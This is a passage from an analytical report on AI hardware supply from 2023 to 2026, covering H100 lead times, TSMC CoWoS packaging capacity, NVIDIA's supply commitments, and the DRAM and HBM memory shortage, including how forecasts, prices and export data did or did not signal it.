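|---|---|---|
| August–October 2023 | 36–52 weeks, for servers | Omdia |
| Late 2023 | 8–11 months | UBS |
| February 2024 | 3–4 months | UBS |
| Spring 2024 | 8–12 weeks | Dell Taiwan |

These appear to be quoted lead times, since none comes with records of when orders arrived. Some are for GPUs and others are for complete servers, which need more parts. Dell sells servers, so it had some interest in advertising short waits. The starting point also varies a little between sources. Windows Report's *Looking for a Nvidia H100 AI GPU* gives 40 to 52 weeks for the end of 2023.

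In all the reports, the wait fell sharply, so fast that the earlier quotes were probably too long. A customer quoted 11 months in November 2023 would have expected delivery in October 2024, while one quoted four months in February 2024 would have expected it in June. Either NVIDIA served the later customer first, or the earlier customer received its order months sooner than quoted.

Little's law gives a rough check on whether extra production could explain the fall in waiting times. The mildest version of the UBS figures is a fall from eight months to four. If monthly output at the end of 2023 is one unit, an eight-month wait means a backlog of eight units. Analysts' estimates of packaging capacity imply that output grew by about 40% over the next three months, so NVIDIA would have shipped about 3.6 units. At the new rate of 1.4 units a month, a four-month wait means a backlog of 5.6 units.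 New orders must then have totalled only 1.2 units over the three months, or 0.4 a month, well under half of what NVIDIA was shipping.

Real demand did not collapse like that, as NVIDIA's quarterly data-centre revenue rose from $14.5 billion in late 2023 to $51 billion two years later. More likely, customers cancelled duplicate orders, or sellers had quoted cautiously when they didn't know how much they would receive. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s H100 AI Chip No Longer Out of Reach* (2024) relayed reports that some large buyers had begun to resell their H100s, as one would expect if they had ordered too many. Tom's Hardware also suggested that US restrictions on sales to China might have freed some supply.

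Observers disagreed about what the shorter wait meant. UBS thought it might mark a peak in NVIDIA's near-term growth, but still raised its earnings forecasts. Knight, in *Lead times for Nvidia's AI GPUs narrow, suggesting expanded production capacity*, relays two explanations: NVIDIA was planning for capacity to grow faster than orders, or it was already shipping more than it was receiving in new orders. Both are compatible with strong demand. Growth continued for more than two years after the wait for this one product shortened, so the shorter wait was not a sign that the AI boom was ending.

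Dell's figure of 8 to 12 weeks is also shorter than the time it takes to make an accelerator. Epoch AI estimates that the factory produces an accelerator's logic dies about 16 weeks before shipment and that packaging takes place about eight weeks before. A customer who waited ten weeks was therefore buying a chip that TSMC had started making before the order came in. By spring 2024, NVIDIA and its partners must have had unclaimed H100s in production or in stock.

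### Why packaging set the limit

The packaging shortage continued after the H100 became easier to get. Epoch AI identifies CoWoS packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, after which memory became the main bottleneck. In October 2024, TSMC said that it would double CoWoS capacity in both 2024 and 2025 but that demand would still exceed supply, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #CoWoS*.

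Packaging limited supply partly because CoWoS had few customers other than accelerator designers. The designers could get more logic wafers by outbidding other buyers, but more packaging required new production lines. These lines cost less than a leading-edge chip factory. The most advanced chipmaking processes rely on lithography machines that cost more than $150 million each, and CoWoS does not need them, according to a TrendForce report on packaging margins. This helps explain how TSMC could double CoWoS capacity in a year once it decided to.

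Accelerators also kept getting larger, so each wafer of packaging capacity produced fewer of them. The industry measures package size in reticles. One reticle is the largest area that a lithography machine can expose at once, about 858 square millimetres. TSMC now makes packages of 5.5 reticles and plans a 14-reticle version for 2028, which could hold about 20 stacks of high-bandwidth memory, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026). A standard 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, enough for at most 14 packages of the current size or five of the planned size. The wafer's round edge reduces both numbers further.

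A forecast of packaging capacity in wafers can overstate growth in the number of accelerators when packages get larger. If TSMC doubled its capacity while the average package also doubled in size, it would produce roughly the same number of packages as before, though each would contain more computing power.

### Estimating a capacity that TSMC does not publish

Epoch AI's year-end figures for TSMC's CoWoS capacity come from TrendForce and SemiWiki, a website about the chip industry.

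| End of year | Estimated wafers a month | High estimate above low |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | 23% |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 14% |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 15% |

The estimates differ little compared with the growth in capacity. Even the lowest figure for 2024 is more than twice the highest for 2023. But a 15% difference matters when judging whether supply falls short of demand by 10% or by 20%. At the end of 2025, the difference between estimates was 10,000 wafers a month, nearly as much as TSMC's whole capacity two years earlier.

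TSMC publishes growth rates, which allow a partial check of analysts' estimates. The midpoints of those estimates imply that capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025. This roughly agrees with TSMC's statement that it would double capacity each year. Jun He, its head of advanced packaging, also said in August 2026 that capacity had nearly doubled in each of the past three years. But analysts may base their estimates on these statements.

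A growth rate is also of little use without a starting point. According to TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026), TSMC plans to expand CoWoS capacity by more than 60% by 2027. That would mean at least 112,000 wafers a month if the growth is counted from the end of 2025, or at least 208,000 if it is counted from the roughly 130,000 that some investors expect for 2026.

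Annual totals can also confuse because they differ in scope. In June 2025 DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher with its own research arm, forecast 1.313 million wafers worldwide for 2026, with 28% of them "CoWoS-like" packaging from firms other than TSMC. TrendForce later relayed a projection by investors of about 1.3 million for TSMC alone. The two totals are almost the same, but the expected output of TSMC had risen by more than a third.

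### The Blackwell fault and the reported order cuts

Two episodes in 2024 and 2025 produced news that looked like evidence about packaging or demand and was mostly about something else.

In early August 2024, journalists reported that a design flaw would delay large shipments of Blackwell, the successor to the H100's Hopper generation, by three months or more. NVIDIA said later that month that it had changed a mask, one of the stencils for printing circuits on a wafer, to increase the share of chips that worked. It expected production to ramp up in the quarter ending in January 2025 and to bring in several billion dollars of revenue. In October, Jensen Huang said that the flaw was entirely NVIDIA's fault and that TSMC had helped to correct it.

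A design fault and a packaging shortage both delay accelerators for customers, but more packaging lines would not have fixed the mask. Capacity figures would not have revealed the problem either, because they measure how many wafers a foundry can process, not how many dies work. If a wafer holds 40 dies, a fall in yield from 90% to 60% cuts the number of usable dies from 36 to 24, which reduces output by a third even though the foundry processes as many wafers as before.

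Reports about the first deliveries conflicted too. TechPowerUp covered a claim that the GB200 NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, would ship only in January 2025. Dell said it was already shipping the racks and the cloud company CoreWeave was a customer. The two accounts may have referred to different deliveries, because a supplier can deliver a few racks to a favoured customer long before most buyers get theirs. NVIDIA sold about $11 billion of Blackwell products in the quarter ending in January 2025, well above its own forecast. The fault had delayed sales by a few months without reducing demand.

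That same January, analysts reported that NVIDIA was cutting its CoWoS orders at TSMC. Packaging orders come months before finished accelerators, so a real cut would have been an early sign of weaker demand. On a visit to Taiwan, Huang replied that NVIDIA was changing to another type of CoWoS and that its total use of packaging was going up. Hopper used CoWoS-S, which has a single silicon interposer. Blackwell mainly uses CoWoS-L, in which small silicon bridges connect neighbouring chips, which makes larger packages practical. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, also dismissed the talk of cuts.

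The analysts could have been right about CoWoS-S and still wrong about the total. An outsider would have needed figures for both types to check, and neither company published them. Later evidence favours Huang's account. Estimated capacity nearly doubled during 2025, and by June 2025 DIGITIMES expected CoWoS-L to make up 75% of TSMC's CoWoS by the end of 2026.

Doubts about NVIDIA's orders nevertheless persisted. In June 2025, DIGITIMES forecast that TSMC's capacity would grow by only 26% in 2026, to 88,000 wafers a month, because shipments of NVIDIA's high-end GPUs would slow down. It also considered a packaging shortage in 2026 relatively unlikely, since US export restrictions would reduce sales to China while TSMC, Amkor and others were expanding.

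A year later, TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) relayed estimates of 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month for 2026, which is 36–59% above the DIGITIMES figure, and a shortfall of about 20%. DIGITIMES had underestimated supply, but it had underestimated demand by more and so did not foresee the shortage. If TSMC reaches 130,000 wafers a month and that still leaves 10% of demand unmet, demand is about 144,000, or 64% more than the capacity DIGITIMES had expected to be enough. Forecasters could estimate existing capacity to within about 15%, but their errors about the following year were several times as large.

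### What NVIDIA's filings reveal

NVIDIA's accounts provide firmer numbers than analysts' reports, but they measure something different. Each quarter the company states its supply commitments, the amount it has promised to pay suppliers for components and manufacturing capacity. These stood at $50.3 billion in late October 2025, according to a copy of the finance chief's commentary at Boardroom Alpha. Alpha Spread's *NVIDIA Corp* reports that this was a 63% rise in one quarter, so the figure for July 2025 was about $31 billion. The commitments had risen to $119 billion by April 2026 and $390 billion by late October.

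Revenue grew much more slowly, from $57 billion in the quarter ending October 2025 (NVIDIA, *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, 2025) to $115.8 billion a year later. Commitments therefore rose from about 0.9 to 3.4 times quarterly revenue. NVIDIA had evidently become much more worried about securing supply or more confident about future sales, and probably both.

Part of the increase comes from longer contracts. Tom's Hardware reports that $69 billion of the $390 billion is due in the first three months, by late January 2027, with $203 billion due in the following fiscal year, $92 billion in the year after that and $26 billion later. A company that signs for three years instead of one triples its commitments even if it buys no more each year. Higher prices also raise the total, which matters because multi-year memory contracts account for most of the latest increase.

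The total also covers wafers, memory, substrates and packaging together, so it can't show which of them is scarce. It differs from NVIDIA's overall obligations of $518 billion, which include cloud services and data-centre leases. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) notes that these are contractual obligations over several years, not money already spent.

NVIDIA's commitments show what it intends to buy, but suppliers may be unable to deliver it because some of the capacity does not exist yet. NVIDIA and Amkor, for instance, aim to more than quadruple Amkor's capacity for interposer wafers in South Korea by the end of 2028. If construction runs late, the commitment will stay on NVIDIA's books even though the accelerators have not been made.

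Purchase commitments can also lead to losses. After the US government began to require an export licence for the H20, an accelerator NVIDIA had designed for China, the company took a $4.5 billion charge in the quarter to April 2025 for excess stock and purchase obligations, according to a summary of its accounts by Game Industry Library (2025). Until then, an outsider would have seen those obligations as a sign of strong demand.

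Prepayments are somewhat better evidence, because the buyer hands over cash that the supplier can use to build capacity. NVIDIA is advancing $1.1 billion to KYEC, a Taiwanese chip-testing company, to reserve capacity at new American facilities due to reach high-volume production in April 2027. It is also paying a multibillion-dollar advance to the substrate maker Ibiden. In November 2026 Colette Kress, NVIDIA's finance chief and interim chief executive, indicated that more prepayments or other financial help for suppliers could follow. NVIDIA knows its supply chain well and has little reason to finance testing and substrates unless it expects them to run short.

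NVIDIA said during the early Blackwell period that demand would exceed supply for several quarters, according to Fusion Worldwide's *Why GPU and HBM Supply Is Still Broken in 2026* (2026), and Kress said much the same in November 2026. Because these statements hardly changed in two years, they don't help date the start or end of a shortage. The components that executives name are more useful. Kress listed wafers, substrates and advanced packaging as the critical parts whose supply NVIDIA was working to expand, according to IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027*.

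On the same call she said that NVIDIA had secured its memory supply and locked in packaging capacity, according to *輝達柯蕾絲說台積電高層親赴送暖 宣布與景碩矽品合作 點名多家台廠*, an article on the Taiwanese news site UDN. This is consistent with the list, because NVIDIA can have a firm claim on a large share of TSMC's packaging and still want more. Other buyers have to make do with what remains, so NVIDIA's secured supply is not evidence that the shortage has ended for them.

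### Has the packaging gap narrowed?

Two estimates from the first half of 2026 disagree on whether the CoWoS shortage will ease soon. *Masters of the Supply Chain* (Bajarin, 2026) projected that supply would fall 25–30% short of demand through 2027. In the June estimate relayed by TrendForce, the gap shrinks from about 20% to about 10% by the end of 2026 and narrows further in 2027.

Bajarin and the June estimate agree fairly well about supply. Bajarin says TSMC is aiming for 140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, the top of the June range. If capacity rose steadily from 70,000 to 140,000 wafers a month during the year, it would average 105,000 a month, or 1.26 million in total. According to Bajarin, NVIDIA has secured about 650,000 of these, roughly half.

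The disagreement is therefore mostly about demand. With supply at 140,000 wafers a month, a gap of 10% implies demand of about 156,000, while a gap of 27.5% implies about 193,000. Neither estimate comes with a public definition of demand, which could mean signed orders, customers' requests or an analyst's forecast of accelerator sales. Requests are the easiest to inflate. If a tenth of the wafers requested are duplicates or precautions, supply already meets the remaining demand when the gap measured from requests is 10%.

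The June figure is also less authoritative than later accounts suggest. The Taiwanese newspaper Economic Daily News quoted it from unnamed institutional investors, and TrendForce's news service, which works independently of TrendForce's research team, repeated it. techsoda then attributed the capacity and gap figures to "TrendForce's tracking" and dated the 20% figure to early in the year instead of June. A reader who found all three reports might mistake them for separate sources, although they all trace back to the same one.

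TrendForce was more cautious, expecting in April 2026 that the severe shortage would "begin to ease slightly by 2027" as TSMC expanded and customers took orders elsewhere. Continuing CoWoS shortfalls at TSMC had already brought extra orders to ASE, a large Taiwanese packaging company, according to *Foundry 2.0*, an analysis for IDC (Zeng, 2026). The June estimate added 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month of new capacity at such partners, which would bring the industry total close to 200,000. Intel offers a competing technology, EMIB, which connects chips through small silicon bridges in the substrate.

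Evidence from later in the year suggests that the gap narrowed but did not close. In August Jun He said of CoWoS, "We haven't fully met demand yet, but we're getting very close", though he had reason to reassure customers who were considering Intel. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that CoWoS was still in short supply in September. In October TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, promised enough capacity to meet customers' needs (*TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, Focus Taiwan, 2026).

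On the same October call, an analyst asked Wei whether TSMC would help customers who had chosen Intel's packaging and then could not get enough of it. Wei indicated that it would, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*. TSMC would probably not have suggested this if it saw no prospect of spare capacity, though Wei gave no quantity or date. A gap closer to 10% than 30% seems more plausible for late 2026, but the public evidence can't establish a number.

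### Whether leading-edge logic is now the limit

As the packaging shortage eased, leading-edge logic became harder to obtain. The shortage is in TSMC's 3-nanometre generation, N3. According to TrendForce, AI chips moved from the 4-nanometre process to the 3-nanometre one between late 2025 and 2026, before most high-end phone and PC processors had moved on to 2 nanometres, so both groups needed the same factories at once.

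Customers can't easily leave TSMC, because designers usually settle on a manufacturing process one to three years before production and Samsung and Intel are behind TSMC at this level. According to VectorShift's summary of the call, TSMC's management said in January 2026 that customers regarded its silicon as their main bottleneck, ahead of electricity. Fusion Worldwide, which distributes electronic components and benefits when buyers are anxious, cites TSMC as saying that demand for its most advanced wafers was about three times supply, though inflated orders make that ratio hard to interpret.

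TSMC's 3-nanometre process grew from 25% of the company's wafer revenue in the first quarter of 2026 to 33% in the third, while the 5-nanometre family fell from 36% to 28% (周, 2026, *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*). Revenue reflects prices and shipments rather than demand, but the shift is consistent with TSMC's decision to convert 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre work, which is faster than constructing a new building.

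TSMC's construction plans are better evidence that it expects the shortage to last. In October 2026 it announced an additional 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, due to start volume production in the first half of 2028 (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). It also brought forward production at its second Arizona factory to the third quarter of 2027. Neither project will supply wafers in early 2027. Companies seldom commit to a factory that will take well over a year to start production if they expect the shortage to end in months.

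Whether logic is now the main limit depends on who is buying. TrendForce credits NVIDIA with noticing the shortage early and reserving wafers, packaging, memory and substrates together, while delays in securing critical components held back Google's growth. Chen reports that NVIDIA and Apple still dominate TSMC's advanced capacity, although Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna, has recently obtained more 3-nanometre wafers. For a designer with enough memory under contract, wafers may well be the constraint. For the industry as a whole, techsoda argues that the bottleneck has moved to high-bandwidth memory. Jun He of TSMC names memory and substrates, leaving out the wafers and packages that his own company makes.

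### How long accelerators take to arrive

Delivery times for accelerators in late 2026 are harder to establish than they were for the H100. techsoda wrote in mid-2026 that the easing of the packaging shortage had not shortened lead times for AI chips, but gave no figure in weeks. NVIDIA said in November that demand exceeded supply, also without giving a figure. Epoch AI's production lags imply that a chip not yet started needs at least 16 weeks to go from logic fabrication to shipment, plus any time in a queue. If a supplier has to add packaging or memory capacity first, Fusion Worldwide puts the delay at 12 to 24 months.

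NVIDIA said that its largest cloud customers brought Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, into production in about one month, half the time that Grace Blackwell systems took. This measures how fast they put the equipment into service, not how long ago they ordered it.

Waits depend heavily on each customer's contract, so a single average would describe this market poorly. Bajarin writes that smaller AI chip designers are finding that their announced deployment dates are "aspirational targets, not commitments", because the biggest customer controls so much of the packaging.

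## The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

Outsiders can follow memory supply much more closely than packaging. Ordinary DRAM has daily spot prices, regular contract prices, inventory estimates and export statistics, so the shortage that began in 2025 is a good test of how much warning such data give. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the kind accelerators need, is harder to follow because makers and buyers negotiate its price privately, usually once a year.

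### How HBM takes wafers from ordinary DRAM

HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same wafers at Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, so until new factories open, making more of one means making less of the other. HBM also needs more silicon for the same amount of memory. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 HBM accounted for 18% of all DRAM wafers but only 8% of all bits, the units of memory capacity. HBM therefore used about 2.5 times as much wafer per bit as other DRAM ((18/8) / (82/92)).

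| End of year | HBM share of wafers | HBM share of bits | Wafers per bit, relative to other DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 8% | 2.5 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 22% | 9% | 2.9 |
| 2027 (forecast) | 30% | 13% | 2.9 |

If the total number of wafers stayed the same while HBM's share rose from 22% to 30%, ordinary DRAM would get 70 of every 100 wafers instead of 78, a cut of about 10%. But the makers are adding wafers and getting more bits from each, so the supply of ordinary DRAM should still grow, though more slowly than one would expect from the new factories.

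This competition for wafers helped cause the shortage. Reuters (2025) reports that memory makers moved production to HBM after the release of ChatGPT and planned to stop making DDR4, an older type of ordinary DRAM. Demand for ordinary DRAM then rose because many data centres needed to replace old servers and phones sold better than expected.

A shortage of ordinary DRAM can also spread back to HBM. TrendForce estimates that since the first quarter of 2026, a wafer used for a common server module of DDR5, the current type of ordinary DRAM, has brought in more revenue than a wafer of HBM. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* puts the two at nearly the same price, although HBM costs roughly three times as much to make. This gives memory makers a reason to switch wafers back to DDR5 unless HBM buyers pay more. The price of ordinary server memory is therefore also worth watching for anyone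 waiting for accelerators.

### Stocks, spot prices and contract prices

The table combines TrendForce's estimates of stocks and contract prices with TechInsights' spot prices for 2025. The last stock figure comes from KB Securities, and the contract figures for the second and third quarters of 2026 come from press reports. The contract figures are changes in the price of ordinary DRAM from the previous quarter.

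| Quarter | Makers' stocks | Buyers' stocks | Contract price | Spot price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2024 | Above normal | – | +3–8% (forecast) | – |
| Q4 2024 | 13–17 weeks | PC makers reducing them | PC memory falling | – |
| Q1 2025 | – | PC makers reducing them | −8–13% (forecast) | – |
| Q2 2025 | – | – | – | Up 4% on the year in April |
| Q3 2025 | 3–8 weeks in July, 3.3 at the end of September | About 10 weeks | – | Nearly triple the year before in September |
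| Q4 2025 | 2–4 weeks in October | Falling for most buyers | +45–50% | Rising |
| Q1 2026 | Nearly exhausted | – | +90–95% (forecast) | – |
| Q2 2026 | – | – | About +80% | – |
| Q3 2026 | Under 10 days | – | About +40% | – |
| Q4 2026 | – | – | +10–15% (forecast) | DDR4 falling and DDR5 edging up in November |

A mild surplus preceded the shortage. In spring 2024 memory makers still had too much stock and TrendForce thought demand was lukewarm, according to Asia Business Daily's *In Q4 Last Year, Decline Compared to Q1 Increase*. I-Connect007's *Passive Buyer Strategies Drive DRAM Contract Prices Down Across the Board* describes PC makers running down their stocks that winter because sales were weak and prices were falling.

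Makers' stocks seem to have fallen before spot prices rose, with contract prices following later. Stocks fell from 13–17 weeks in late 2024 to 3–8 weeks in July 2025, well before contract prices jumped in the fourth quarter. Spot prices were barely above their year-earlier level in April but nearly three times that level in September, according to TechInsights figures reported in Cyprus Mail (2025). There are no stock figures between late 2024 and July, so some of the fall may have come after April, when spot prices were also starting to rise.

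How early the warning came also depended on access to the data. TrendForce's *Record-Low Memory Stock Could Signal Supercycle Ahead, Likely Peaking by 2027* (2025) gave the figure of 3.3 weeks on 30 September, when spot prices had already nearly tripled. Reuters published the longer series in December. Paying subscribers may have had months of warning, but readers relying on these two articles had almost none. TrendForce lists its monthly HBM bulletin at $20,000.

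Estimates of the stocks also differ a lot. TrendForce estimated makers' stocks at two to four weeks in October 2025, down from 13–17 weeks in late 2024. TechInsights put average DRAM stocks at eight weeks that quarter, down from ten a year earlier and 31 in early 2023. The two firms probably count different holders or products. TrendForce's figures would have triggered an alert set at four weeks, but TechInsights' would not have, so it is safer to compare each series with its own past.

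Even that comparison is little help in predicting how long a shortage will last. The 3.3-week figure for September 2025 matched the low of 2018, when the industry was near the peak of a boom. This time prices kept rising for more than a year.

In late 2025, buyers seem to have been using memory faster than they could replace it, although some were surely also over-ordering. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) reported that by 19 November stocks were falling at American and Chinese cloud companies, server makers and PC makers. If hoarding had been the main cause of the shortage, those stocks should have grown. Buyers' stocks had averaged about ten weeks in September, which might have suggested hoarding. Tobey Gonnerman, president of the distributor Fusion Worldwide, said in October that customers were placing double and triple orders, and that data-centre operators had been "swimming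 in DDR5 server memory" six or eight months earlier.

Contract prices change at different times because companies negotiate at different times. In the fourth quarter of 2025, contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose 45–50%, but Samsung's average selling price rose by about 40%, SK Hynix's by around 25% and Micron's by only 17%. Micron's results alone would therefore have made the shortage look much milder. Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026) attributes Micron's smaller increase to earlier negotiations and SK Hynix's to its larger share of HBM, whose price changes less.

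### TrendForce's record on DRAM prices

TrendForce's first forecasts of ordinary DRAM prices got the direction right but were too low in four successive quarters. In September 2025, it expected contract prices to rise 8–13% in the fourth quarter. By late October, it expected 18–23% and said another upward revision was likely. Prices actually rose 45–50%.

Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026) reports a TrendForce forecast that memory prices would rise 55–60% in the first quarter of 2026, which the firm had raised to 90–95% by late February. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) forecast a rise of 58–63% for the second quarter, and its *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) forecast 13–18% for the third. IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* later put the increases at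 about 80% and 40%.

These errors compound. If prices had risen by the midpoint of each first forecast, they would have reached about 3.2 times their starting level after four quarters, but the later figures imply about 7.2 times. A buyer who budgeted for memory using the first forecasts would have had less than half the money needed.

The 40% figure for the third quarter may be too high as a market average. MegaObzor's *Samsung сохранила лидерство на рынке памяти* reports TrendForce's own estimate that industry-wide DRAM revenue grew by only 24.5% that quarter, to $192.6 billion. Revenue includes HBM and sales under long-term agreements that limit price rises, so both figures could be right for different parts of the market.

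Other forecasters also underestimated the rise. TechInsights' *The Ceiling Became the Floor* (2026) reports that average DRAM prices in the first quarter of 2026 exceeded the firm's highest scenario, which analysts had treated as an absolute ceiling.

The forecasts were still useful to readers who tracked their revisions. They were repeatedly revised upward, so each increase was a reason to expect prices above the new range. But the forecasts covered only about the next quarter. By the time TrendForce published its first forecast of a steep rise, it was too late for new factories to ease the shortage.

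### Why HBM prices gave a late signal

On 29 October 2025, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) predicted that HBM contract prices would be lower in 2026 than in 2025, because three makers were competing to sell HBM3E, the leading generation at the time, and buyers held healthy stocks.

SK Hynix said the same day that it had already sold its entire range of memory for 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Boom* (2025). The two statements are compatible, because a maker can sell everything it will produce at a low price.

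TrendForce changed its view of HBM3E prices within two months. Its *HBM Market Bulletin* (2025) of 16 December said that the expected fall had narrowed significantly. Two days later, its *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025) forecast a slight rise.

According to the December report, NVIDIA began negotiating its 2026 supply with the three makers in May 2025, when buyers had more bargaining power, so early prices for 2026 were well below those for 2025. Sellers gained bargaining power in the third quarter as cloud companies bought more DDR5. Some makers then moved capacity to DDR5, accelerator designers ordered more HBM, and the makers were able to renegotiate contracts they now considered too cheap.

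In June 2026 TrendForce predicted that HBM contract prices would multiply in 2027. It said yearly pricing had kept HBM contracts from reflecting the quarterly rises in ordinary DRAM. Without renegotiation, a price agreed in May 2025 would still apply to a delivery in December 2026, 19 months later. An outsider who watched only HBM prices might have concluded that supply was adequate, because those prices reflected conditions before the shortage.

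The price of DDR5 would have been a better guide to HBM prices. In its October report, TrendForce correctly predicted that DDR5 would become more profitable than HBM3E in early 2026, and noted that memory makers might then shift capacity to DDR5 or ask more for HBM. This pressure did push HBM prices up, but TrendForce had given more weight to competition and inventories.

The June forecast can't be scored yet, because the deliveries it covers begin in 2027. SK Hynix has said that next year's prices will reflect the higher value of HBM4, which fits the forecast but doesn't confirm a several-fold increase. According to IT之家, NVIDIA is considering stacks of eight DRAM dies instead of twelve for its planned Rubin Ultra accelerator. Each accelerator would have a third less memory, and the same supply of dies could equip 50% more accelerators. NVIDIA would be unlikely to accept that loss of memory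 if it could get enough HBM.

In September 2024, analysts at Morgan Stanley had also warned that HBM supply could exceed demand in 2025, and they downgraded SK Hynix. SK Hynix did not experience a glut. Its managers said in October 2025 that its AI memory had been continuously sold out since 2023. By then its share price had roughly tripled since the start of the year.

The pessimists were partly right, since prices of ordinary DRAM weakened in the winter of 2024–25. TrendForce expected ordinary DRAM prices to fall 8–13% in the first quarter of 2025, but only 0–5% with HBM included, so HBM was holding up the average. HBM buyers also had enough bargaining power to get lower prices in May 2025. Buyers who used the warnings to bargain would have done well that spring, but waiting for a glut would have left them facing a shortage.

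### What South Korean export data add

South Korea is home to two of the three big memory makers, so its customs figures cover much of the world's supply. The figures come from export declarations, so they can be used to check what makers and analysts say. The unit value, which is the value of exports divided by the number of units, is a rough measure of price. In December 2025, the unit value of memory chips was 42% higher than a year earlier and 20.3% higher than in the previous three months, its highest level since at least 2016, according to S&P Global's *Electronics Supply Chain Outlook* (2026).

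The export figure confirmed the shortage, but spot prices had already nearly tripled by September, so it came too late to serve as a warning. Export values lag spot prices because makers ship most memory at prices they agreed earlier.

Unit values also rise when the mix of products shifts toward more expensive ones. Suppose 95% of exported chips are ordinary DRAM at $10 and 5% are HBM at $100, so the average is $14.50. If HBM's share rises to 10%, the average becomes $19, an increase of 31%, although neither price has changed. S&P Global notes that growing HBM sales contributed to the December rise, but total exports can't show how much.

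Export volumes help distinguish a shortage from a boom in sales. Memory exports from South Korea, mainland China, Japan and Taiwan grew by 16.7% in the three months to November 2025, but growth had slowed markedly despite strong AI demand. Slower growth in shipments while prices rose quickly suggests that supply was limiting sales.

General surveys of electronics demand would have wrongly indicated falling demand for memory. S&P Global's index of new orders for consumer electronics was 46.9 in December 2025, its lowest since February 2024. A reading below 50 means orders are falling. Phone and PC makers were selling less while cloud companies bought the memory.

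### How long-term agreements change what outsiders can see

Binding contracts are replacing the handshake deals that buyers once relied on. These contracts include prepayments of 25–30%, Citi analyst Peter Lee told Hindustan Times. Micron calls its version strategic customer agreements and said in its *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026) that they contain specific multi-year commitments, unlike its earlier long-term agreements.

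By June 2026 Micron had signed 16 take-or-pay contracts running from 2026 to 2030. Under these contracts, a customer must pay for the agreed volume even if it no longer wants it. Fortune (2026) reports that customers had backed the contracts with $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit, which are payment guarantees from banks.

These contracts give outsiders some useful figures. By the end of September, customers' financial commitments to Micron had risen from $22 billion to $32 billion, and contracted future revenue from about $100 billion to about $150 billion, according to The Business Times' *Micron’s AI-fueled revenue forecast blows past estimates, backlog swells*. The commitments therefore equal about 21% of the contracted revenue, slightly below the range Lee gave. Deposits that large make duplicate orders unlikely.

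But the contracts make prices less informative. Micron's agreements set a minimum price and a maximum close to the market level in the second quarter of 2026. Once a customer's price reaches the maximum, it stops rising however severe the shortage becomes. MegaObzor reports TrendForce's estimate that price limits in long-term contracts now cover almost half of memory purchases. If those prices did not rise in the fourth quarter of 2026, an average increase of 10–15% would mean that other buyers were paying 20–30% more. The slowdown in contract prices during 2026 therefore overstates how far the shortage has eased.

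In a glut, the minimum price would make average contract prices fall less than the market price, and customers would still have to accept memory they did not need. Unwanted stock would build up at cloud companies and server makers, where outsiders have little data on it, instead of at the memory makers.

Changes in demand should appear first in orders that the contracts do not cover. This may already have happened in late 2026, when some Chinese cloud companies cut their planned 2027 purchases of server DRAM outside their long-term agreements. People News' *DRAM漲價恐提前反轉 為何阿里巴巴、騰訊成變數？* reports that North American cloud companies took up most of the freed supply, so total demand hardly changed. It also describes weak buying on the spot market while customers of Nanya, a smaller Taiwanese memory maker, asked to extend contracts from three months to three years. Spot prices alone would not have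 shown that demand for longer contracts.

Contracts are not completely secure either. HBM makers renegotiated their 2026 prices when the market moved in their favour, and a large customer could demand the same if prices collapsed. Framework, an American PC company, told Hindustan Times that its memory suppliers had backed out of agreements and that it no longer assumes anything about an order until the supplier fills it.

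### Buyers at the factory gate

Some buyers monitor the memory makers in person. Technology executives told Hindustan Times that some of the biggest AI companies house employees just outside Samsung's chip factories to check in daily and keep deliveries on track. These employees might hear of a problem the day it happens, months before it could affect a quarterly report. The visits are also a form of lobbying, since Samsung decides who gets scarce memory. In October and November 2025, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent sent executives to Samsung and SK Hynix to ask for larger allocations, according to Reuters.

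Buyers have also offered to help pay for new factories. According to the investor Carl Kawaja, Elon Musk said he had offered Samsung a long-term purchase commitment and then financing guarantees for new plants, and Samsung's chairman replied each time that everyone else was offering the same. The story is third-hand and Samsung declined to comment, but it fits Lee's description of customers sharing the cost of new factories.

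An offer to finance a factory suggests that the buyer expects to need the memory for years, because a new plant cannot help with next quarter's shortage. Orders can be much less informative. In October 2025 Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta told Micron that they would take as much memory as it could deliver, at any price, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. These orders specified no quantity, so Micron could not meaningfully add them to a backlog.

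Small buyers may get no reliable warning. W5 Technologies, an American maker of defence equipment, heard in late May 2026 that its servers were on their way. Days later, the supplier said it had given them to a "more important order". Until then, W5 would have recorded the delivery as on schedule.

### What "sold out through 2029" means

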